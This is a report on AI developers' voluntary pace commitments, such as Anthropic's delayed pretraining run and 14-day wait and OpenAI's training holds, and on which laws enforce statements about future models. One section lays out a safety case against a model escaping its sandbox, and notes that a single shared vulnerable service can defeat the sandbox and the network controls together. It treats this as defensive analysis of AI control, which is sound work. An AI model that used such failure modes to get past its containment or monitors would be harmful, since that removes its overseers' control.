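In his essay of 30 November 2026, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security for its next generation of models than it had at the time. Anthropic therefore delayed one model, which he didn't name, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Smaller research continues in the meantime. He said that no incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the delay.

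That last point matters because earlier pauses had followed trouble. Fortune (2026) quotes Roon, a popular commentator who welcomed the training pauses that OpenAI and Anthropic announced in the summer. He hoped that next time the companies would act before they lost control of anything, as the November delay is meant to do.

Amodei calls six weeks very substantial because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. The run moved from November to January, by at least six weeks, but no exact dates are given, so the delay could be six to thirteen weeks. The company's share prospectus gave the delay as "more than a month", and Tech Trenches reports that the delay's stated purpose was to protect the weights better against theft. By the time of the essay, alignment was a second purpose.

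Mathur reports that Anthropic has used the extra time to move dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and to start moving more than 100 others, including some senior team leaders. These transfers take many people away from the teams that make models more capable. Anthropic has also set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive training runs.

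It is harder to tell whether the work is enough. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. A reader can't tell from that figure how many issues remain, how serious they are or how many would be acceptable. The delay lasts until Anthropic is satisfied, and Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic alone decides what "satisfied" means.

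*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reproduced the passage from the essay and drew a short discussion of whether the delay is real. One reader asked whether Anthropic might have finished pretraining some models and need its chips for post-training anyway. Others replied that an employee would expose a fake pause, and that faking one would lose trust for very little gain. These are fairly good reasons to believe that the run has been delayed, but much weaker reasons to believe that the standard is high. An employee could reveal that training had secretly begun in December, but would find it harder to show that the company was too easily satisfied in January.

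### The 14-day wait

The same essay introduced a second condition. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic won't use it for research aimed at making future models more capable. Alignment, security and other safety work are exempt.

AI is already speeding up AI research. The evaluation group METR reported in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed around 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's own use of AI. Amodei fears that each model will help to build a better one so quickly that people can't check what is happening.

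This condition is much easier to measure than the one on pretraining, because anyone with access to the company's records could count the days. But the 14 days can pass without anyone learning anything about the model. Researchers can also keep using the previous model during the wait, so Anthropic loses only two weeks of the new model's advantage over the old one. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, and says Anthropic may lengthen its own wait over time.

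People could disagree about what the exemption for safety work covers. If a researcher used the new model to make training more stable, that could be safety work, since unstable runs are harder to monitor, but it would also make future models cheaper to train. Amodei suggests that an outside evaluator could judge such cases. Tech Trenches objects that the essay doesn't say anyone will check the 14-day period or publish a record of what the new model did during it.

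### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, ties the safeguards a model needs to how dangerous its capabilities are. Earlier versions included a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic dropped this pledge in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026 and relies more on published safety roadmaps and risk reports. Semafor, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, and Transformer, in *The end of voluntary pauses*, reported that month that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

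The reason is competition. If only the more careful developers stop, less careful companies will build the same dangerous models. Amodei still holds a version of this view. In November he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might otherwise build the technology first. He added that Anthropic would stop if it concluded it couldn't build AI safely.

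LessWrong reader RogerDearnaley illustrated the argument with hypothetical numbers. If things have about an 80% chance of going well when Anthropic develops very powerful AI quickly, but only 60% when another company does, then Anthropic would lower the chance to 60% by stopping alone.

Those numbers depend on the assumptions that nobody else slows down when Anthropic stops and that Anthropic is the safer developer, which the company isn't well placed to judge. A rival's leaders could make the same calculation about their own company, and then neither company would stop, even if each would happily stop alongside the other. The argument is a better case for a joint pause than for everyone carrying on.

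Critics doubt that the conditional promises will ever bind. In June, Anthropic offered to slow down if every rival did the same, and Tech Trenches called this a pledge the company would never have to keep. The February policy has a similar weakness. If leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, as Amodei says, a "significant lead" may be rare, depending on what Anthropic counts as significant.

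Zvi Mowshowitz has a different complaint about the promise to stop. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he writes that Amodei doesn't explain why he thinks Anthropic can build AI safely, or why he expects to notice, and then stop, if it can't. He also wants Amodei to say plainly whether he would want an indefinite pause if everyone took part.

Anthropic's view of its own readiness has changed quickly. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that in mid-August Anthropic was insisting that its safety measures were solid enough for it not to slow down. By early September it had announced a training pause, and by late October it had decided to postpone its next pretraining run.

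The November delay shows that Anthropic will sometimes slow down without a binding pledge, and it probably went beyond what the company's February policy required. But a pledge to pause requires nothing of a company while its safeguards are adequate, and the company is most tempted to rewrite it when they may not be. It was better for Anthropic to withdraw the pledge openly than to keep the wording and reinterpret it to avoid pausing. Still, anyone who relied on the old pledge when thinking about models due in 2027 was relying on a commitment that Anthropic could withdraw on its own.

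### OpenAI's holds and the safety case

OpenAI's August conditions applied to reinforcement learning. After finding that its coming model Astra might pose critical cybersecurity risks, the company stopped this kind of training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It also held its largest planned frontier run while it did smaller-scale training and evaluations, checked its safeguards and gathered "more evidence of alignment". According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September, the run restarted on 28 August, ten days after the company announced the hold.

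Ten days may have been enough, since OpenAI had begun the work before the announcement and small runs can be informative. But OpenAI had not said how much evidence it needed, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the evidence had met a standard or the company had become more comfortable with what it had.

In September OpenAI supported a more demanding rule, that developers should have to make a safety case before frontier reinforcement-learning runs continue. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a stated activity is acceptably safe. For a training run, the main claim might be that the model can train for another two weeks without reaching computers outside the company. A simple case for it could have three parts:

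1. The model's code runs in a sealed environment, or sandbox. The evidence is that skilled attackers tried to break out and failed.
2. If the sandbox fails, network controls keep the model off the internet. The evidence comes from tests in which engineers deliberately compromise one part of the system.
3. If both fail, monitors raise the alarm in time. The evidence is how often they catch staged escapes.

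Setting the argument out like this helps critics find its weak points. If the sandbox and the network controls each fail once in a hundred attempts, and their failures are independent, both should fail together once in ten thousand attempts. But if both depend on one vulnerable service, a single attack could defeat them, and the rate of joint failure could be close to one in a hundred. To address this kind of risk, OpenAI has been removing potentially vulnerable shared services from its research systems and designing its controls so that one compromise isn't enough to give access to the internet.

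A safety case is much better than a company's statement that it feels ready. But it doesn't settle how safe is "acceptably" safe, and a company that writes and accepts its own case can easily be too optimistic. Safety cases also work better for reinforcement learning than for pretraining, because before pretraining begins, a developer can test the sandbox and the network but has to base its argument about the model's behaviour on earlier and smaller models.

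### Pachocki's common limits

Pachocki's proposal of 22 November would take some of the decision away from individual companies. He wants developers to agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross them until people's ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone. His example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which check the reasoning a model writes before it answers for signs of bad intentions. Once developers reached the milestone, they could agree on the next limit.

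Timing is part of his argument. bdnews24's *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026) reports his warning that AI-driven advances in training methods, which he thinks possible by 2027, could outpace monitoring and safety. He hasn't set a limit, but he expects new capabilities in the log-perplexity range of 0.68 to 0.70, which shows roughly where a limit might be useful.

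A per-token limit would treat companies unequally. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, each with a total loss of 760. If one tokenizer divides the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,200, the average losses per token are 0.76 and 0.63, and the second model appears to have passed the range that worries Pachocki. Suleyman's per-byte measure would remove this particular difference.

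O’Shei (2026) argues in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate* that a model's skill at predicting text doesn't show what it will do with access to real software. He would rather base limits on whether models can complete tasks, respect restrictions on their access and behave safely in isolated environments.

Tests for dangerous skills measure the danger more directly than loss does, but they need a model that already has those skills. Developers can measure loss from the first step of pretraining and often forecast it before then, so they could refuse to start a run that they expected to cross a limit. If the limit were a minimum loss of 0.70 and the forecast might be wrong by 1%, they would have to aim for about 0.707 to be safe. Loss is one of the few quantities that could be used to limit pretraining in this way.

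Even with a perplexity limit, a company could stop pretraining just above the limit and then do as much reinforcement learning as it liked, because better reasoning doesn't lower perplexity. The "other measurements" would have to detect this, and Pachocki leaves them for developers to work out. Developers would also have to agree on a number for the milestone, such as how many staged deceptions a new monitor must catch, because any new monitor is in some sense a successor to the old ones.

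OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, supports the proposal, but according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026), neither Pachocki's post nor TechCrunch's report on it describes another developer agreeing to it. Developers have shown some sympathy for the general idea. Fortune reports that before the summer's pauses, Pachocki, Amodei and two other Anthropic founders signed a letter asking the US government to help build a way to slow frontier AI if necessary, and that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it within hours. Competition law may hinder a private agreement to hold back products. According to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*, Amodei thinks governments may have to grant limited exemptions for cooperation on safety.

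### Who decides, and what follows a breach

The table gives each condition's answers to the four questions.

| Condition | Measurable? | Who judges? | Can the author change it alone? | What follows a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's old pledge to pause without adequate safeguards | Partly; "adequate" takes judgment | Anthropic | Yes, and it did | Criticism |
| Anthropic's 2026 policy, with no pause unless it has a significant lead | Poorly; rivals' progress is partly secret | Anthropic | Yes | Criticism |
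| Anthropic's delay of pretraining until it is satisfied | The start date, by insiders; readiness, hardly | Anthropic | Yes | Lost trust; legal risk if the prospectus was false |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | The days, yes; the exemption, less so | Anthropic, perhaps with an evaluator | Yes | Criticism, if anyone finds out |
| OpenAI's August hold on its largest run | No; it set no amount of evidence | OpenAI | Yes | Criticism |
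| A safety case before frontier reinforcement learning continues | Depends on the claims in each case | OpenAI, unless outsiders review it | Yes, while it is voluntary | Criticism |
| Pachocki's common limits | Loss, once developers agree on a text and a unit; the milestone, not yet | Undecided | Not after others agree, though it could leave | Undecided |

The voluntary conditions do worst on the last two questions. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei presents his company's measures as experiments, not permanent commitments. That is honest, and it makes sense to try a 14-day wait before recommending a longer one to everybody. But it also lets Anthropic end the wait at any time without breaking its word.

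Outside evaluators could help judge whether a developer has met its conditions. In September Amodei committed Anthropic to giving a team of them lasting, employee-like access, which he called the key to verifying any promise about pace. He compares them to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. An evaluator inside the company could confirm when pretraining began and see what a new model did in its first 14 days. So far, the access has been narrower than promised. METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic, but the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to Tech Trenches. Mowshowitz thinks developers have held back partly to protect their intellectual property. Unlike a bank supervisor, METR also has no regulator behind it that can punish the company.

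Amodei accepts that self-regulation isn't enough and wants legislation to provide someone to judge compliance and a penalty for violations. He proposes that frontier companies assess the risks to alignment, monitoring and security each time they begin training a new frontier model or using one internally. Regulators could block training that posed an unacceptable risk. He prefers this to a cap on computing power, and would stop models that passed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. He doesn't propose values for the thresholds, leaving them to a qualified agency. Mowshowitz supports compulsory risk assessments but worries that a company could technically comply by writing a report that reveals very little.

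A draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress leaked in October. It was more specific and much weaker. According to Tech Trenches, only the Commerce Department could ask for a halt, and a federal judge would decide. The department would have to show an imminent risk of more than a billion dollars in damage, or of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. The draft has numerical thresholds, an outside judge and a real consequence, so it answers the four questions better than anything in the table. But it would be very hard to persuade a judge that a model with no weights poses an imminent risk, so the power would be of little use before a training run.

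## Which statements about a future model the law enforces

No general law requires a company to train a model it has announced. A statement about a future model is enforceable only under a narrower rule, usually because it misled a buyer or investor, became part of a contract, or appears in a document that a regulator requires. The consequences range from a request to change an advertisement to a ban on selling the product.

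### Praise, predictions and claims

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive advertising under Section 5 of the FTC Act. The agency treats an advertisement as deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that affects the decision to buy. Consumers can't sue under Section 5, but they can sue under state consumer laws, usually to recover what they overpaid.

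Suppose a company sells a phone whose assistant will run on a model it hasn't trained yet. If it advertises the phone with "our most exciting assistant ever", a buyer has almost no case, because nobody can prove the statement false. Lawyers call such vague praise puffery. In *Southland Sod Farms v. Stover Seed* (1997), a dispute about grass seed, a federal appeals court contrasted puffery with specific and measurable claims, which a court can test.

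If the company advertises that it expects to release the assistant next spring, it is making a prediction, and missing that date doesn't by itself make the prediction a lie. Under California's Civil Code, a promise is deceit if the person making it never intended to keep it. Consumer statutes often don't require proof of intent, but the buyer still has to show that the prediction was misleading when the company made it. The best evidence of that is usually in the company's files.

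An advertisement that shows the phone finding a flight number in the owner's email is riskier for the company. Viewers will probably assume the phone can already do this. If the software doesn't exist, the claim is false when the advertisement runs, even if the company hopes to build it later.

Australian law is stricter about predictions. Under section 4 of the Australian Consumer Law, a statement about the future counts as misleading if the speaker had no reasonable grounds for it, and the speaker has to produce evidence of those grounds. A developer there that announced a model for next spring would need evidence such as a training plan and a contract for the chips.

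The FTC's cases about AI have mostly concerned existing products. Loeb & Loeb's *When AI Marketing Gets Ahead of AI Engineering* (2026), a law firm's analysis, lists several. Workado advertised its detector of AI-written text as more than 98% accurate, but testing put the figure at 53%, and the FTC's proposed order would stop such claims unless the company had reliable evidence. DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer", had to pay $193,000 and notify its subscribers. Air AI's settlement, over software that supposedly replaced customer-service staff, included an $18 million judgment. A consumer regulator would have very little basis for a similar case against Fenrua Labs, which has only targets and nothing on sale, because these cases all involved claims that could be checked.

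### Apple's more personal Siri

The leading case about advertising AI before it exists concerns an upgrade to Apple's voice assistant, Siri, which Apple announced in June 2024 as one of its Apple Intelligence features. The new Siri would draw on the user's messages and calendar, understand what was on the screen and take actions in several apps. Information Age's *Apple to pay iPhone users over delayed Siri AI* describes the demonstration, in which a user asked about their mother's flight and lunch plans and Siri found the answers in messages and emails. Apple then advertised the features worldwide with the iPhone 16.

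The phones went on sale without the new Siri. Other parts of Apple Intelligence arrived in stages between October 2024 and March 2025, but that March Apple announced that the Siri features would come later, and it withdrew the advertisements.

The National Advertising Division, a self-regulatory body that reviews American advertising, made the first formal judgment. It can't issue fines or orders, but it can refer an advertiser to the FTC. BBB National Programs' *National Advertising Division Recommends Apple Discontinue or Modify Availability Claims* (2025) summarises the division's decision of 22 April 2025. Apple's web page listed features under the words "Available Now", although some hadn't been released. The division found that this gave the impression that all of them were available when the iPhone 16 launched, and that footnotes didn't correct it. Apple disagreed but said it would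 follow the recommendations.

The division closed the Siri part of its inquiry without reviewing the claims, because Apple had permanently withdrawn its video of the more personal Siri while the inquiry was under way. The buyers' lawyers nevertheless describe the decision as a finding that Apple had presented the updated Siri as available, and so does AFP's report, published in Khaleej Times as *Apple agrees to $250 million settlement over AI Siri claims* (2026). Advertising decisions like this one aren't binding, but they can gain some force when lawyers quote them in court.

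Buyers had begun suing on 19 March 2025. They argued that they wouldn't have bought the phones, or would have paid less, if they had known the phones lacked the new Siri. Clarkson Law Firm's *Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) gives the buyers' side and outlines Apple's defences. Apple replied that it had said from the outset the features would arrive over time, and that it had already delivered nearly two dozen other features. It also argued that people buy iPhones for many reasons, so it would be hard to show who had relied on the Siri advertisements.

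Apple also argued that buyers have no damages once the advertised features arrive, citing *Waller v. Hewlett-Packard* (2013), in which a software update had supplied a missing feature. This argument could matter to any company that sells a product before training the model behind it. Loeb & Loeb think it could be a powerful defence, though no court tested it in Apple's case. It seems convincing when the delay is a few weeks. But somebody who replaces a phone every three years and waits two years for a feature has lost most of the feature's value, even if the update is free.

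The two sides agreed in principle in December 2025, and in May 2026 they filed a settlement under which Apple pays $250 million without admitting wrongdoing. The buyers' experts had used a survey to estimate that the Siri marketing raised the price of a phone by 5.5%. With an average price of about $1,110 and 37 million phones, that comes to

0.055 × $1,110 × 37,000,000 ≈ $2.26 billion.

The settlement is about 11% of this. The buyers made the estimate themselves and Apple would have disputed it at trial, so the true loss may have been much smaller. Still, the premium comes to $61 a phone, while the standard payment under the settlement is $25.

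Even $25 depends on most people not claiming. If the court allows all the fees and costs the buyers' lawyers expect, about $174 million will be left, enough to pay $25 each for 7 million phones, just under a fifth of those eligible. With fewer claims, the payment can rise to as much as $95. If every eligible owner claimed, each would get less than $5.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Approval of Class Action Settlement* (17 July 2026) makes no finding on whether Apple broke the law. Claims are due by 21 December 2026, according to AARP. The order set the final hearing for September 2027, but the judge later moved it up to 24 February 2027. Payments are expected to begin several months after the hearing, according to MacRumors' *Siri AI Settlement* (2026). The German news agency dpa-AFX reported in *Apple-Aktie etwas tiefer* that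 Apple introduced an AI-improved Siri in the United States shortly before mid-September 2026, with some functions based on Google's Gemini model.

So the law made the announcement expensive for Apple but did not force it to deliver what it had announced. The buyers' claim also depended on their having bought phones. If Apple had shown the same video but sold no phones that were supposed to run the new Siri, they would have had nothing to recover.

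### What investors can enforce

Investors can also lose money when a planned product turns out to be further away than they thought. Kessler Topaz's *Apple, Inc*, from the lawyers for one group of shareholders, describes their suit over Siri. South Korea's National Pension Service leads the suit, which the consumer settlement doesn't cover. The shareholders allege that Apple barely had a working prototype in June 2024 and demonstrated the features with video mock-ups of technology that didn't exist. According to CNA's *Apple seeks dismissal of fraud lawsuit over Siri AI, Epic injunction*, Apple answered that nothing proved it knew at the time that the work would take longer than expected. By late August 2026, both sides had finished their written arguments on Apple's request to dismiss the case.

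Shareholders who sue under the main American anti-fraud provision, Section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act, have to prove that the company knew a statement was false or was reckless about it. For statements about the future, companies have further protection. Congress created a "safe harbour" in the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995, so that companies could discuss their plans without facing a lawsuit each time one failed. It expressly includes management's plans for the company's products, and it works in either of two main ways:

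- The company identifies the statement as forward-looking and attaches meaningful warnings about what could go wrong.
- The investors fail to prove that the person responsible actually knew the statement was false or misleading.

A meaningful warning has to be specific. Suppose a company plans to start training a model in January. A warning that it hasn't secured enough chips, or that it will postpone the run if security work isn't finished, is much more useful to investors than a statement that actual results may differ from expectations. If the chip supplier has already cancelled, warning that it might cancel is misleading. A federal appeals court applied this principle in *In re Alphabet* (2021) to Google's parent company, which had warned of security risks without disclosing a problem it had already found.

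The safe harbour also doesn't protect statements about the present. It can cover "we will begin training in January", but not "we have begun training", which is already true or false when the company says it. In the Siri case, Apple's forecast that the features would arrive with the iPhone 16 looks forward, so the shareholders will probably need evidence of what its executives knew. But if the June 2024 demonstration implied that working software already existed, the safe harbour doesn't protect that claim.

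The safe harbour covers only companies that already file reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), so private companies can't use it. It also excludes statements made in connection with an initial public offering, when a company first sells its shares to the public. Anthropic's shares have been listed since 19 November 2026, and the safe harbour doesn't apply to anything in the company's prospectus, including the statement that it had decided to postpone its next pretraining run.

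Under Section 11 of the Securities Act, investors who bought shares covered by the offering documents can sue over an important false statement in them without proving that the company knew it was false. Somebody who paid $100 a share in an offering and still holds the shares when they are worth $80 could claim up to $20 a share, less any part of the fall that the company shows had another cause. The statement that Anthropic had decided to postpone the run would have been false when investors relied on it if the company had never made that decision. But if Anthropic had made the decision and later changed its mind, the statement would still have been true, so investors could not enforce the delay itself.

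Now that it is listed, Anthropic can use the safe harbour for later statements about its models, as long as they aren't connected with the offering. Amodei's essay came eleven days after the listing, so a lawyer could argue about whether it was connected with the offering.

The safe harbour applies only to private lawsuits, so the SEC can bring a case that shareholders couldn't. In March 2024 it charged two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, with misrepresenting their use of AI. They settled for a combined $400,000 in penalties, a small sum for a large developer. The SEC's enforcement director at the time, quoted by Loeb & Loeb, told companies to check whether such claims described what they were doing or were "simply aspirational". The same test would apply to a company that raised money by describing a planned model as a finished one.

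### When a specification becomes a warranty

A buyer with a contract doesn't have to prove deception. If the seller didn't supply what it promised, an honest mistake is generally no defence.

Under Section 2-313 of the Uniform Commercial Code, which most American states use for sales of goods, a seller's statement of fact, promise or description becomes an express warranty if it forms part of the basis of the bargain. The seller needn't use the word "warranty" or intend to give one, but opinions and praise don't count. Courts have disagreed about whether software is a "good", and access to a model over the internet looks more like a service. Developers and their business customers therefore usually write the warranties they want into the contract.

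Suppose a hospital orders a model that a developer will train next year to draft discharge letters. In the contract's technical annex, the developer promises that the model will process 128,000 tokens at once and that doctors will judge at least 90% of its letters acceptable on an agreed set of 500 cases. If they accept only 441, or 88.2%, the developer has broken the contract, even if its engineers did everything they could. The hospital might get a corrected model, a refund or damages, depending on the remedies in the contract. If the developer had promised only "industry-leading accuracy", the hospital's lawyers would first have to argue about what that meant.

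Either an architecture plan or a behaviour specification could go into such an annex. The architecture plan is easier to enforce if the buyer receives the weights. If a clause required a model to follow OpenAI's Model Spec, the contract would also need to identify the version, the test prompts, the judge and the pass mark.

Sellers often write contracts that exclude their public plans. Under one common clause, the signed document is the whole agreement, which makes it difficult for a customer to rely on an earlier blog post. Under another, the customer agrees that the purchase doesn't depend on any future feature. Ordinary chatbot users generally get the service "as is", with no promise that it will match a published specification.

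European consumers have stronger rights under the EU's Directive 2019/770 on digital content and services, which requires a product to have the qualities a consumer can reasonably expect, taking into account the trader's public statements, including advertising. If it doesn't, the consumer can ask the trader to fix it and, if that fails, get a price reduction or end the contract. These rights depend on a contract for an actual product, so someone who has only read about a planned model and waited for it does not have them.

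### Duties written for AI developers

The rules described so far also apply to makers of phones and grass seed. Legislators have recently added duties specific to large AI models, some of which start before the weights are finished.

#### The European Union

Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose "systemic risk" if its training takes more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Article 52 requires the developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks after the model passes the threshold or "it becomes known" that it will. According to the Act's introductory text, developers can know this before training ends because they allocate computing power in advance.

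A developer might leave the length of a run undecided to put off knowing whether it will cross the threshold. To address this, the Commission's guidelines ask developers to estimate the compute before a large pretraining run starts. If the estimate is over the threshold, the two weeks begin then.

The compute rule shows why an architecture plan alone can't settle whether this duty applies. At an assumed 40 billion active parameters, Fenrua's Mosaic design would reach the threshold after

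10²⁵ / (6 × 40 × 10⁹) ≈ 42 trillion tokens.

With conventional attention, the model would have 73 billion active parameters and would reach the notice threshold after only 23 trillion training tokens. Fenrua would not have to give notice of a 10-trillion-token run under either assumption.

The notice is meant to alert the regulator that a large model is coming, and it doesn't oblige the developer to go ahead with the run. Other duties for models with systemic risk include assessing and reducing those risks, reporting serious incidents and protecting the weights. The Act exempts research and development before a model goes on the market, which is hard to reconcile with a duty to report a model still in training. The Commission responds by treating a model's life as beginning with its large pretraining run, but a developer that never intended to offer the model in Europe would have a good argument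 that the duty didn't apply.

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also fine a developer for supplying incorrect or misleading information in answer to a request.

The Act covers risk management in general terms, and the details are in a voluntary code of practice that the Commission published in July 2025. Under the code's safety and security chapter, a signatory must prepare a safety framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission. The framework must set out the levels of risk the company would accept and the points during development at which it will run lighter tests. The company must also estimate when it expects to build a model that exceeds its next risk level, which is a forecast about weights that don't exist yet. A fuller report on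 each model is due when the company puts it on the market.

Signing the code gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies with the Act. If the company ignores its own framework, the Commission can consider that when deciding whether it has broken the law. This makes the framework more enforceable than the voluntary safety conditions that developers set for themselves, although the company still writes it.

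#### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, has a threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations. It covers developers who have trained a model with more computing power than that, or have started training one and intend to use that much. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the strictest duties. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it.

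SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than a billion dollars in damage, in a single incident. The risk can arise from developing a model as well as from releasing it, so a company whose framework sets a condition on training would break the law if it started training without meeting that condition.

A company could avoid breaking the law by changing its framework first. It has to publish any important change, with its reasons, within 30 days, but it doesn't need permission. If Anthropic's old pledge to pause had been in such a framework, the law would have allowed the company to drop the pledge openly but not to ignore it.

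SB 53 also prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how they manage it. Large developers may not mislead the public about whether they are following their frameworks. Statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are exempt. If a company announces that it has met all its safety conditions for a training run starting next week, but knows that a required security test failed, the statement is a violation even though the model has no weights yet. A sincere forecast that the model will be safe would probably be exempt.

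Only California's Attorney General can seek penalties under these rules, up to $1 million for each violation. A leading model costs far more than that, so the publicity may matter more to a large company than the fine.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and largely follows California's approach. Large developers will have to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred. California allows 15 days for most incidents. New York's Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and false statements count as violations. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee the developers.

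| Rules | Before or during training | By the time of release | Highest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Notice within two weeks of knowing that a model will pass 10²⁵ FLOP | Information for businesses that build on the model; public summary of the training data | €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher |
| EU code of practice, for signatories | Safety framework within four weeks of the notice; tests at set points | Safety report on the model | None of its own; the Act's fines apply |
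| California's SB 53 | Published framework, which the developer must follow | Public report on the model's uses, limits and risk assessments | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Published framework | Similar disclosures to California's | $1 million, then $3 million |

SB 53 doesn't cover a company training its first model above California's threshold until training has started, so such a company gets the least advance supervision in the state. A company that is already covered must have its framework in place while it plans its next model. None of these four sets of rules requires a developer to get a regulator's approval before it starts training.

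### A plan that binds: medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves plans for future weights in medical software. A company normally needs the FDA's authorisation to sell a program that, say, finds strokes on brain scans, and an important change to the program can require another application. This suits machine learning poorly, because developers may want to retrain a model every few months as new scans arrive.

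Section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which Congress added in 2022, lets the FDA authorise a "predetermined change control plan" together with a device. The company can then make the changes in the plan without applying again. In its guidance for AI devices, the FDA asks companies for a description of the planned changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks.

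Suppose, for example, the stroke program's plan allows retraining on images from new makes of scanner. The protocol requires the company to test the retrained model on 400 scans of confirmed strokes that it kept out of training. The model passes if the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate is at least 90%. If it finds 372 strokes, its rate is 93% and the lower end is about 90.5%, so the company may release it. If it finds 368, its rate is 92% but the lower end is about 89.3%, so the company has to keep selling the old version. A real protocol would also limit false alarms and check the results for different groups of patients.

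The FDA would have authorised the new weights in this example before anybody had trained them. It doesn't need to predict exactly what retraining will produce, because it has approved the limits and the test. The company can't lower the pass mark after a disappointing result, since a significant change to the plan needs a new authorisation. It also can't use the plan to turn a stroke detector into a program that recommends drugs, because the changes must stay within the device's intended use. If the company sells a version outside the plan that needed its own authorisation, the FDA can issue a warning, ask a court to stop the sales or have the products seized.

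The arrangement depends on an earlier model. The FDA reviews a working device first and authorises later changes to it, so it doesn't approve a company's first set of weights from a description alone. The test may also be too narrow. If all 400 scans came from two hospitals, a model could pass and still do badly at a third.

Nobody has a comparable plan for a general-purpose model as a whole. Users may ask such a model to write a poem, repair a database or explain a brain scan, so it has no single intended use from which to draw 400 representative cases. OpenAI chose the prompts for its own Model Spec test, and no regulator has approved a minimum score that its models must reach before release. A developer could more plausibly get a binding plan for one narrow medical product built on a general-purpose model. The developer would then have to keep the underlying model fixed, or test each new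 version against the plan before letting doctors use it.

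## Announced models that came late, changed or were dropped

The law rarely makes a developer deliver a model it has announced, so customers have to judge whether to plan around an announcement. Economists use the term "preannouncement" for a public statement about a product that nobody can buy yet. If the product comes very late or never, people in the computer industry call it "vaporware". Most research on preannouncements concerns ordinary software and hardware, but much of the reasoning also applies to AI models.

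### Why companies speak early

Sorescu, Shankar and Kushwaha (2007, Journal of Marketing Research) list four audiences for a preannouncement: customers, competitors, investors, and the firms that distribute or resell the product. By preannouncing a product, a company may keep customers from signing with a rival, but it also warns the rival and risks embarrassment if the product doesn't appear.

Customers matter most when a product becomes more useful as more people use it. In *Installed Base and Compatibility*, Farrell and Saloner (1986) studied what happens when such a product is incompatible with an older one. The first people to switch lose the most from being out of step with everyone else, so an industry may stay with the old product even if the new one is better. A preannouncement can change this by persuading buyers who haven't chosen yet to wait, so that the new product has users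 as soon as it arrives. But if the new product takes over, it strands the owners of the old one. Farrell and Saloner found that a preannouncement could raise or lower overall welfare, and they considered only truthful announcements.

Some evidence suggests that buyers wait for announced products. When a company announced DIVX, a rival to the DVD that lasted about a year on the market, people adopted DVDs more slowly, according to a 2003 study by Dranove and Gandal.

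A company may also want to discourage competitors. In *Truth or Consequences* (2001), Bayus, Jain and Rao modelled a firm that deliberately announces a product it can't deliver on time, so that rivals won't develop their own. They also examined 123 important software products announced between 1985 and 1995, and found that 47% were more than three months late. Some of the missed dates may have been bluffs and others honest mistakes, but a customer couldn't tell which when the product failed to arrive.

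*Vaporware, Suddenware, and Trueware* adds that neither firm knows whether the new product will find a market, and each has a private estimate. An announcement might then backfire by revealing that the announcing firm thinks the market is promising. Scaring off rivals seems a fairly weak motive for the leading AI developers anyway, since they all keep building general-purpose models whatever the others announce. They have more to gain from keeping customers and investors.

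### Should a buyer wait?

*Vaporware* (Choi, Kristiansen and Nahm; working paper 2005, journal article 2010) gives a rule for when a buyer should wait for a new product. The old product is worth w to the buyer in each of two periods, so buying it now is worth 2w. A buyer who waits gets nothing in the first period and w + s in the second, where s is the extra value of the new product. Waiting is therefore worthwhile if s is greater than w.

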